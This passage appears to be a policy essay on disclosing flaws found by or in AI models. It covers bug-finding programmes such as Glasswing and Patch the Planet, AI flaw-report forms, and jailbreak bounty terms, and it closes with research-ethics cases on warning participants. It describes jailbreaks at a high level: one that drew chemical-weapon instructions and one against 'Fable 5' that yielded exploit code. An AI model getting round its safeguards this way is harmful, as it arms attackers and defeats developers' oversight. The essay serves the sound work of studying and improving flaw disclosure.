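In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security holes. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results up to 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, but had fixed only 97 of the bugs.

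Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day, acknowledges that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic gives other reasons for the low count, including that most reports were still within the 90-day window and that maintainers sometimes fix bugs without announcing it. But it concedes that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

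Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without first checking them by hand, which it says maintainers requested. A maintainer who wants early warning may prefer an unchecked report, but then has to find out whether the bug is real.

Some of the reports included candidate patches. Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a patch when it has the source code and its tools produce one. It labels the patch with its origin and offers to help the maintainer bring it to production quality. FFmpeg's account on X, which had complained loudly about Google, said of Anthropic, "there are real patches they sent", according to the forum post *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*.

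Anthropic's public figures don't show how many reports included a patch, or whether maintainers fixed those bugs sooner. Comparing its reports with and without patches would be more useful than any comparison between companies, because both kinds would come from the same finder.

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that the company had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects by 2 November, and that maintainers had patched 629 of the bugs. The share patched had risen from 6% in May to 12%. Outside firms had confirmed that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real. However, that figure includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Maintainers still spend time on reports of these bugs, even though the reports are accurate.

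In October, Anthropic began letting open-source projects opt in to unreviewed vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. *OSS Scanner*, the service's page, recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. Projects that join do more of the checking themselves, but they have agreed to it.

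### Engineers who bring the patch

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, which offers open-source projects help from engineers as well as bug reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the engineers first ask maintainers what help they want. They then search for flaws with OpenAI's models, reproduce the findings, remove duplicates and reassess how serious each flaw is. They also write and test patches, but the maintainers decide whether to accept them.

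Trail of Bits engineers wrote in *Introducing Patch the Planet*, "Anyone can file an issue, flex, and walk away." In the first week, they opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had already merged 37 of their patches. Those patches didn't all fix vulnerabilities, since the work included new tests, automatic security checks and features that maintainers had been meaning to add.

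Trail of Bits privately reported a set of problems to aiohttp, a Python networking library, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. They didn't need patches from Trail of Bits because they had the time and knowledge to act on a clear report.

By late October, Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. It classed 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 as having a fix awaiting the project's decision, and 466 as having a merged fix. The 1,357 probably include some reports that turned out not to need a fix, because the three groups add up to the total, which includes reports closed during checking.

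| | Project Glasswing, 2 November | Patch the Planet, late October |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects | 680 | 70 |
| Reports | 5,087 | 2,036 |
| Average reports per project | 7 | 29 |
| Fixed | 629 | 466 |
| Share fixed | 12% | 23% |

These figures don't establish that sending engineers doubles the share of bugs that get fixed, because the two programmes' reports may differ in age. A programme that sent most of its reports last month will have fewer fixes than one that sent them in June. Using figures from about the same date removes some of this distortion. Comparing Patch the Planet's October figures with Glasswing's from May makes the difference look almost fourfold.

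The maintainers in Patch the Planet have agreed to take part, so they may be readier than most to review patches. Trail of Bits also initially committed its entire security research staff, so each project got far more attention than Anthropic could give each of 680. Anthropic counts a bug as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whereas Trail of Bits counts fixes merged into the code, which may happen well before a release. Anthropic prioritises serious vulnerabilities, while the Trail of Bits list includes many of medium or low severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) adds that users of a patched project may not have installed the patch.

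How quickly a flaw is fixed may depend as much on who owns the code as on who writes the patch. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

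Either programme could run a fairer test of whether patches help. It could write patches for a few hundred confirmed bugs of similar severity, include them in a random half of the reports, and compare how long maintainers took to release a fix in each group. It should also record how much time maintainers spent on each report, since correcting a poor patch could take longer than writing a new one.

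Both companies also have a commercial interest in these programmes. Anthropic's May update promotes Claude Security, and OpenAI gives participating projects ChatGPT Pro, API credits and conditional access to its own security tool. The companies' models also get publicity from the bugs they find and the merged patches they help write. A commercial motive doesn't make a good patch worse, but it is a reason to want someone outside the companies to measure the programmes' effects.

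### Less time for the people who must repair

Maintainers will soon have less time to respond. In November, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would cut its 90-day limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that, from January 2027, the company would normally allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Both argue that AI has made others more likely to find the same bug while the maintainer is still working on it.

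Vendors had warned Google that a very short limit might make them fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones reported by others. Some might also decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Google is therefore introducing the change in stages. Anthropic acknowledges that its new limits may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will keep including a patch or other mitigation where possible. It seems fair to expect finders who set shorter deadlines to give more help in meeting them.

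Many maintainers, though, now find it harder to assess reports than to write patches. Valsorda thinks the bottleneck is working out which reports describe real problems, and that an outside researcher can't help much with this unless the maintainer already trusts them. William Woodruff, another maintainer, replied that he was handling well over a dozen reports a week. Many described genuine defects, but it was unclear whether those defects mattered to a typical user.

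The curl project, which maintains a popular data-transfer tool, suspended its vulnerability-reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but then found he couldn't argue that answering such reports was the best way to protect users. One prolific finder of Go security bugs replied that maintainers should build closer relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda agreed that this would have been worth the effort with that researcher, but doubted that it would be often enough with others. Patch the Planet is trying to build such relationships on a large scale, and it depends on OpenAI's support.

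### How often patches go wrong

Even patches that projects accept sometimes fail. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Frank Li and Vern Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes did not completely fix the vulnerability, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. The projects had already accepted these fixes, so the rates are weak evidence about the quality of patches that strangers submit.

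DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. A patch was successful only if it stopped the attack without breaking the program's functions. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

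Passing such tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes a trial of three AI repair systems on 209 flaws from 20 projects. The researchers first checked whether each patch stopped the known attack and passed the project's existing tests. More than 40% of the patches that passed these basic checks then failed the tests that human programmers had written for their own fixes. Some of the failing patches may have fixed the flaw but handled an input differently from the human fix. But a maintainer who relied on the basic checks would have accepted many patches that needed more work.

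Newer models probably write better patches than those systems did, but OpenAI still had engineers review every security issue before sending it to a maintainer. The company said its models are highly capable of finding and patching flaws but warned that they also produce many false positives. A maintainer who receives a false report with a convincing patch may spend an afternoon reviewing an unnecessary change.

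Even a good patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watched open-source projects could often get a head start of weeks or months on public disclosure. AI has made finding flaws this way easier, and Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch appears. People who haven't installed the patch may be in more danger after its release than before. So a finder who has a patch should normally send it privately with the report.

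### Why the custom does not transfer to a closed model

A software patch is easy to test. The maintainer can run the input that used to crash the program, check that it no longer does, and run the project's other tests. Once the maintainer merges the patch, everyone who installs the next version gets the fix.

An outside evaluator can't merge a change into a closed AI model or submit one through anything like a pull request. She can send the developer a failure report with a system prompt attached, though the channels for such reports are much newer than those in software security. But if the failure comes from training, her prompt isn't a draft of the repair in the way that a rough patch is.

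She can't bypass the developer as Guilfanov did, either. People could install his patch on their own computers against Microsoft's advice, but someone using a health chatbot on a phone can't replace the company's model with a corrected one.

Fixes to a model are also harder to check than software patches. A malicious file will often crash a program every time, but a model's answer to the same question can change between runs, as it did in the clinical tests of safety reminders.

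An outsider can still give the developer a test. Programmers often send a patch with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. An evaluator can similarly send the questions that caused the failure, the rule she used to score the answers and the current failure rate. She should keep some questions back, because the developer could train the model to answer the ones she sends without fixing the wider problem.

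If the fault is in an open-source scaffold, an AI safety researcher can do everything a security researcher can. Suppose a coding agent reports success because its scaffold throws away error messages. The researcher can correct the code, add a test and send both to the maintainers, who can merge the fix without anyone retraining the model.

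## What AI flaw-reporting schemes ask of the person who reports

While open-source maintainers are struggling with too many reports, researchers who find flaws in AI models often don't know where to report them. Since 2025, several groups have proposed forms, reporting programmes and coordinating bodies for AI, largely copied from coordinated disclosure in software security. Under these proposals, the developer makes the repair and the researcher provides better evidence.

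### The standard flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluators to submit flaw reports, and for developers to run programmes to receive them and give legal protection to people who test their systems in good faith. It recommends that the programmes cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, since many companies only reward people who find security holes.

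They also designed a standard report, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It must include information on the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the developer decide what to mitigate first. For flaws in a model's answers, they recommend adding a measure of how often relevant prompts produce bad answers. Their list doesn't include a suggested fix, even as an optional item.

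The researcher who tested the tenancy chatbot could easily fill in most of this. She could mention her two-line prompt in the description, but she would be volunteering it.

Longpre and Appel expect outsiders to help with repairs. They want a reporting channel that keeps the researcher in touch with the developer while the developer reproduces and mitigates the flaw, and they write that thousands of independent researchers could help "find and fix flaws faster". It may be better to offer a prompt during that exchange than in the initial report, because by then the developer has confirmed the problem and can say whether it already has a fix. The developer is still responsible for accounting for the repair. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a public clearing house that would list known flaws and what developers had done about them.

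The clearing house, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, is meant to deal with flaws that transfer between systems. Ruth Appel, a lead author, told Stanford HAI that a flaw in one system can also occur in others trained on similar data or built in a similar way. If a researcher tells only one company, the others may never find out, and publishing once that company has fixed its model may put the other companies' users at risk. The centre would pass her report to everyone affected, including the makers of apps built on the models, and set a suitable delay before publication.

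Fixes may transfer to other models less well than flaws do. A second company can run the researcher's questions on its own model and see right away whether it has the same problem. But her prompt might help that model much less. Omar's warning about invented diseases, for example, worked better on GPT-4o than on the six models overall. If the prompt went to a dozen companies with the report, it would need testing on each company's model.

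### How FLARE-AI takes in a report

Many of the same people then built a website for filing reports. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The table shows five of those systems alongside the new website. CERT/CC, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems.

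| Form | Systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Some of the longer forms still left out information that developers need. Most collected only the model's name, or left further details to an open text box, although a developer also has to know the version and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to.

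A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. After eight steps, the reporter can download the finished report and choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases, with the likely ones already selected.

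Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared the forms on several kinds of information, including mitigation, which they defined as steps "taken or recommended" to reduce or manage the risk. But they don't list mitigation among FLARE-AI's own fields. The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, its impact, the time and a description. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files and plans for publication. A researcher with a fix would have to put it in a text box or attach it.

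The form's designers may have avoided asking for more because of what they heard from the 49 experts they consulted at 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. Security researchers warned that too many required fields would put reporters off. A required field for a fix would probably be especially off-putting to someone who has only found a flaw.

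Academics also doubted that an outsider could always say what had caused a flaw. The draft form had a section on whether training data, feedback or a system prompt was responsible, which people often can't know about a closed model. The academics suggested making such fields optional and adding one for what the system should have done, which seems a good substitute for a fix. The tenancy researcher could write that the chatbot should find out where the user lives before it names a deadline. She would then be telling the developer what a repair has to achieve without needing to know how to make it.

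FLARE-AI launched on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Reports can go to CERT/CC, where, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts review them and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. The designers have left it to later research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

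The tenancy researcher should also send a copy of her report to the advice service herself, because the service is unlikely to be on a list of AI developers and security agencies. The prompt is worth including in that copy because the service can test it the same day.

### Missing channels and silent researchers

Publishing a model's mistake about an eviction deadline is fairly safe, but publishing a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, may not be, because attackers can use it until the developer repairs the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

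Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reportedly all explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply, so attaching a fix would have made little difference.

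OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even resolved ones, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

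These terms could suppress fixes as well as failures. Suppose a researcher in one of the programmes develops a defence that other companies could use. She would struggle to show that it works without disclosing the jailbreak it stops, so in practice she would need permission from the company running the programme to release it.

The companies also decide how serious each jailbreak is, usually by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this encourages them to give low ratings, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation. FAR.AI has good contacts at the companies, but in Gleave's experience the companies listen, dispute the severity, set their own timetable and promise nothing. They may also stay silent for legal reasons, since a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves and would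 gain from paid programmes and public credit, so this is one side's account, although the confidentiality terms they quote are the companies' own.

### Who would do what under a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and should let them inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally offer an independent appeal. Programmes should run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies should also routinely share data on jailbreaks and what works against them.

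In the longer run, an independent clearing house would collect reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. It would keep each finding private for a limited period while the companies fixed their models. It would also help them share mitigations, for example by hosting data for training the filters that block dangerous requests. After that period, the researcher could publish the finding, receive credit for it and collect a bounty funded by the companies.

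In this scheme, the researcher reports flaws and leaves developers to fix them. She might well suggest a defence, but the scheme doesn't depend on her doing so. The clearing house would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix its jailbreaks. This partly answers the worry that free workarounds take pressure off companies, because the figures would reveal a slow fix even if an outsider had offered a stopgap.

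There is good reason not to rely on the outsider's defence anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI researchers consistently find ways round the safeguards that developers deploy. Those developers have far more staff and data than someone filing a report.

Google has rejected the idea of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google holds that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried two of Google's tools, a thumbs-down button with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a legal complaint form. The button gave no acknowledgement, and the form carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method used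 to get a bad answer.

Both may be right about the repair. A developer can often block a reported method quickly, but removing the vulnerability behind it may take years. Slow repairs are still a poor argument against having somewhere to send the evidence. If anything, a company that expects to work on a problem for years has more use for a detailed report than one that can fix it right away.

### What happened to Claude Fable 5

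In June 2026, the US government learned of an alleged jailbreak before anyone had agreed how serious it was. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

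On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration had described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It is unclear from the two accounts how much chance Anthropic had to repair the model first.

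Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour in the paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The researchers had got the model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, as defenders do every day. Kahn (2026) reports that she thought the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop.

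Her objection is a problem for the view that failure reports should come with fixes. If she is right, there was nothing to repair, and attaching a mitigation to the report would have encouraged officials to think there was.

Anthropic built a fix, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, stopped the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many.

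So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the behaviour, but at least partly right if she meant that blocking it would hinder defenders. In July, she was still objecting to "trigger-happy guardrails" for that reason. The fix also required access to the model's safeguards, which Amazon's researchers didn't have. They could have suggested what to block, but Anthropic had to train the classifier and decide how many false alarms its customers would accept.

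### A measure of severity, and somewhere to report

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker ones, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but outside researchers could check it by running the same tasks.

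Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the scale comes with a shared playbook for responding. In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it, for example when the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch. By including that reason, Anthropic partly accepts Google's point.

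If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would probably have scored zero too.

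This means that to show a jailbreak is serious, the person who reports it now has to demonstrate that weaker models and ordinary tools can't do what the jailbroken model does. In June, such a comparison would probably have helped officials more than a proposed fix, because they were deciding whether to take a model away from everyone. An outsider can also make the comparison without the developer's help.

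CNAS would give the government its own standing process for handling reported jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce a jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and judge its severity before choosing a response, from a patch to cutting off access. CNAS's criteria resemble Anthropic's, but companies initially apply Anthropic's scale to their own products. Having an outside body apply either set of criteria would better address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that companies mark their own work.

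Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It doesn't pay, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider its terms much better than usual. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was this open because it was under pressure after the suspension. In August, a researcher who found that Fable 5 would help with a biological weapon still had to apply to the older programme and sign a confidentiality agreement.

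## What clinical researchers owe the people they study

The reporting schemes for AI flaws mostly concern what a researcher should tell a developer. Medical researchers and ethicists have spent longer on what researchers owe the people they study. Suppose a doctor running a trial of a malaria drug notices that a volunteer has dangerously high blood pressure. She isn't studying blood pressure and her grant doesn't pay for treating it, but the volunteer may not know about the problem.

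### Needs that a study uncovers

Ethicists call treatment for such a problem ancillary care. The usual definition, quoted in *Managing ancillary care in resource-constrained settings*, is medical care that participants need but that the study doesn't require for its science or safety, or to make up for injuries it caused. In *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers*, Richardson and Belsky (2004) argued that researchers owe participants less care than a physician owes a patient, but more than the study's written plan requires.

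The partial entrustment account starts from the permissions that participants give. A researcher normally has no right to read a stranger's medical records or take her blood. Someone who allows this becomes vulnerable to the researcher's decisions and so entrusts part of her health to the researcher, whereas a patient entrusts her health as a whole to her doctor. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* explains that the duty arising from partial entrustment is additional to the duty of rescue, which obliges anyone to make a reasonable effort to help a person in danger.

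Richardson and Belsky separate the scope of the duty, meaning which conditions are the researcher's responsibility, from its strength. According to *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa*, scope depends on what the study investigates, which procedures it uses and what participants agreed to. A toothache would probably be outside the scope of a malaria study, but high blood pressure would be inside it if the researchers had asked to measure blood pressure.

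The strength of a participant's claim to care from the researchers depends on how badly she would fare without it, whether she could get it elsewhere, how deep her relationship with the researchers is, how much gratitude they owe her, and what the care would cost. A volunteer in a village without a clinic, whom the team has seen every month for two years, has a strong claim to help with her blood pressure. Someone who visited a city hospital once and has her own doctor has a much weaker claim.

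The researcher who tested the tenancy chatbot had no participants. She wrote the tenants' questions herself, so nobody entrusted anything to her. The same is true of the medical chatbot studies that used fictional patients. She may still have a duty of rescue towards real tenants. Publishing two lines of text would be a reasonable effort, but it would help tenants only if the advice service adopted the text.

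Her position changes if she studies real conversations. Suppose the service shares its records with tenants' permission, and she reads a conversation in which the chatbot told a man he had thirty days to contest his eviction, when he has ten. The closest medical parallel is research on stored samples and records, whose donors the researchers never meet. *Taking it to the bank* argues that these researchers still acquire some duty of care, because the donors agreed, if only indirectly, to let them use the data. It is less clear how strong that duty is.

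The tenant's relationship with the researcher is shallow, but he badly needs help and has no reason to look for it, since he believes the chatbot. He needs the right deadline today, and a better prompt would help only future tenants. If the service has removed the names from its records, the researcher can't reach him, but the service may be able to. If the researcher doesn't know the right deadline, she can still warn that the one he received looks wrong. Researchers who scan brains have a similar difficulty. *A Just Standard* points out that the diagnosis and treatment options are often unclear when a scan shows something unexpected.

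### Who pays for the care

The main objection to ancillary care is that it uses up money meant for research. In *'Guidance should have been there 15 years ago'*, a study of opinion in Malawi, everyone interviewed wanted researchers to take some responsibility for ancillary care, but several opposed making it an obligation. A health official thought an obligation would make research so expensive that it would be hard to sustain. A research nurse said that "there are already people who provide care for other conditions", though she thought researchers should do whatever their study plan promised. Some staff also expected more people to ask for care once they heard that researchers provided it.

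Defenders of the duty accept that it has limits. *Ancillary Care* argues that researchers can't owe unlimited care, because global health also needs the results of their trials. Researchers may also lack the skills to help. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* gives the example of a study of handwashing in schools that finds the schools have no reliable tap water. The researchers can't be expected to build a water supply, but they should work out in advance, with local government or charities, who will deal with such needs.

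Many studies therefore refer participants to local services. This is cheap, but it works badly where those services barely exist. A review of institutions' guidance in 2010–2012 found that half took an explicit position on researchers' own responsibility to provide ancillary care, while the other half recommended leaving it to local services. Opinion has since moved towards treating this care as a duty. *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents* reports that in 2021 CIOMS, a body that writes international research guidelines, became the first to clearly call it an obligation.

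The argument about cost applies quite well to AI. As with Greenblatt's checklist, it is a weak objection to releasing a prompt that already exists, but a good reason not to promise to maintain one for every new model. The argument for referral also applies, with the same weakness. A researcher can leave the repair to the developer with a clear conscience if the developer reads its reports, but if she gets only an automatic reply, she is like a doctor who refers a patient to a clinic that has closed.

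### The Baltimore lead-paint study

In the 1990s, the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, tested cheaper ways of making houses with lead paint safer. Lead dust harms young children's mental development and growth. Removing all of the lead could cost far more than a house was worth, and some landlords had abandoned their buildings rather than pay for it. The Maryland Court of Appeals' *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc.* (2001) describes a plan for five groups of 25 houses, 108 of which took part.

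| Houses | Work during the study | Spending limit per house |
|---|---|---:|
| Lead paint, lowest level of repair | Scraping, repainting and cleaning | $1,650 |
| Lead paint, middle level | The same, plus smoother floors and treated windows and doors | $3,500 |
| Lead paint, highest level | The same, plus new windows and some floor coverings | $6,000–7,000 |
| Lead already fully removed | None | – |
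| Built after 1980 | None | – |

Families with small children lived in the houses. For two years, the researchers were to measure the lead in the dust and in the children's blood. The consent form said that the repairs would not completely remove exposure to lead, but it did not clearly say that the children might accumulate lead or that their blood would help show how well the repairs had worked.

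On 9 March 1993, the institute took dust samples in Ericka Grimes's home that showed "hot spots" with more lead than a fully renovated house might have. In April, Ericka's blood lead was in the normal range (up to 9 micrograms per decilitre). By September it was 32. The institute reported that blood result within two weeks, too late to prevent the exposure. Her mother did not hear about the hot spots until 16 December, nine months after the samples were taken. The institute's dust samples usually took months to process, and the court found no explanation for why they took so long.

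The second family, the Higginses, moved into a house that had already received the middle level of repair. The institute collected 533 micrograms of lead per square foot from the first floor with a special vacuum, but its wipe samples were below the state's limit of 200. In its first letter to the mother, the institute mentioned only the wipe samples and said that no area had more lead than a completely renovated house might. The institute argued that the state's limits applied only to wipes, although it had earlier compared the two methods and suggested that the vacuum might be better at collecting dust from cracks and rough surfaces.

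The mother said the letter had misled her. If she was right, it gave her false assurance even though its figures were accurate. An AI researcher could mislead readers in the same way by scoring a prompt with two methods and publishing only the better score.

### A duty to warn, but not to repair

Both families sued. The trial judges dismissed the cases before trial, ruling that the institute owed the families no legal duty. One judge called the institute "sort of an institutional volunteer". The Court of Appeals disagreed, holding that researchers who recruit people into a potentially hazardous study normally have a special relationship with them, and that these consent forms were also contracts. Participants were therefore entitled to prompt and continuing warnings about the risks. The court sent both cases back for trial without finding the institute liable.

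The ruling became notorious because it also held that parents could not consent to a child's participation in research that offers the child no treatment and carries any risk. Judge Raker objected that nobody had asked the court to decide so much, and that a jury should settle the facts. But she agreed that researchers must tell participants about potential hazards completely and promptly, so all seven judges supported the duty to warn.

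The court did not recognize a duty to repair. The families argued that the consent forms obliged the institute to repair their homes again if lead dust reappeared. The court answered in a footnote that the forms contained no such obligation, and did not discuss the matter further.

The institute had promised something in between when it said it would discuss the test results and the steps a family could take to reduce its exposure. At the hearing, its lawyer agreed that it had given families kits and encouraged them to clean the hot spots better. Such a recommendation makes a warning much more useful. Researchers can tell a mother to clean a dusty windowsill, or a tenant to check his deadline with the court, without first running a two-year trial.

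The repairs needed a trial because nobody knew whether $1,650 of scraping and painting would keep the lead down, so the institute was not withholding a cheap remedy that it knew would work. The same researchers had already found in an earlier study that dust could remain in treated houses or return to them. They therefore planned to measure the dust and the children's blood immediately after the work and six more times over two years, since the first reading alone might have led someone to declare a house safe too early.

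A result from thirty conversations with a chatbot is rather like that first reading. Medicine requires a treatment to be tested before doctors use it, which is a good reason not to release the two-line prompt yet. The researcher has no such reason to keep quiet about the failure, so she can tell the advice service and its users about the wrong deadlines today and publish the prompt when she has tested it.

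Testing should also take her much less time. The institute needed children to live in the houses, but she can try her prompt on four hundred invented tenants without putting anyone at risk. A prompt needs more testing if it could do more harm. Asking tenants where they live might annoy a few of them, while a bad instruction about when to call an ambulance could kill someone.

One judge suspected that the institute had a reason to delay its warnings. Parents who learned of a danger might move out, and the study depended on their children staying. An AI researcher would have a similar conflict if she followed real users of a faulty chatbot for a year and needed them to keep using it. She would have a milder one if she kept a failure secret until a conference accepted her paper.

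### How far the court's reasoning extends

The legal duty covers fewer AI researchers than the ethical argument does. The court distinguished researchers who recruit people or create hazardous conditions from those who compile existing statistics. A researcher who recruits volunteers to use a health chatbot for a month resembles the first kind, while one who reads old conversation records is more like the second. The ruling therefore gives the people in those records little help, even if partial entrustment gives them some.

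In *Kennedy Krieger Inst., Inc. v. Partlow* (2018), a later case about the same repair study, the Maryland Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, extended the duty to a child who lived in one of the study's houses but had not enrolled. The judges divided 4–3, according to Lexis Legal News' *Split Maryland High Court*. If judges split that closely over a child living with a participant, a court would probably hesitate to find that an outside evaluator owes a legal duty to everyone who might open an app.

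Even where researchers have a duty, they may not have broken it. In Maryland Courts' *Tyron White v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2015), a man who had taken part as a child in one of the institute's lead-treatment studies claimed that it had exposed him to harmful levels of lead. The trial judge dismissed several of his claims and the jury rejected the rest.

### Committees that advise but do not treat

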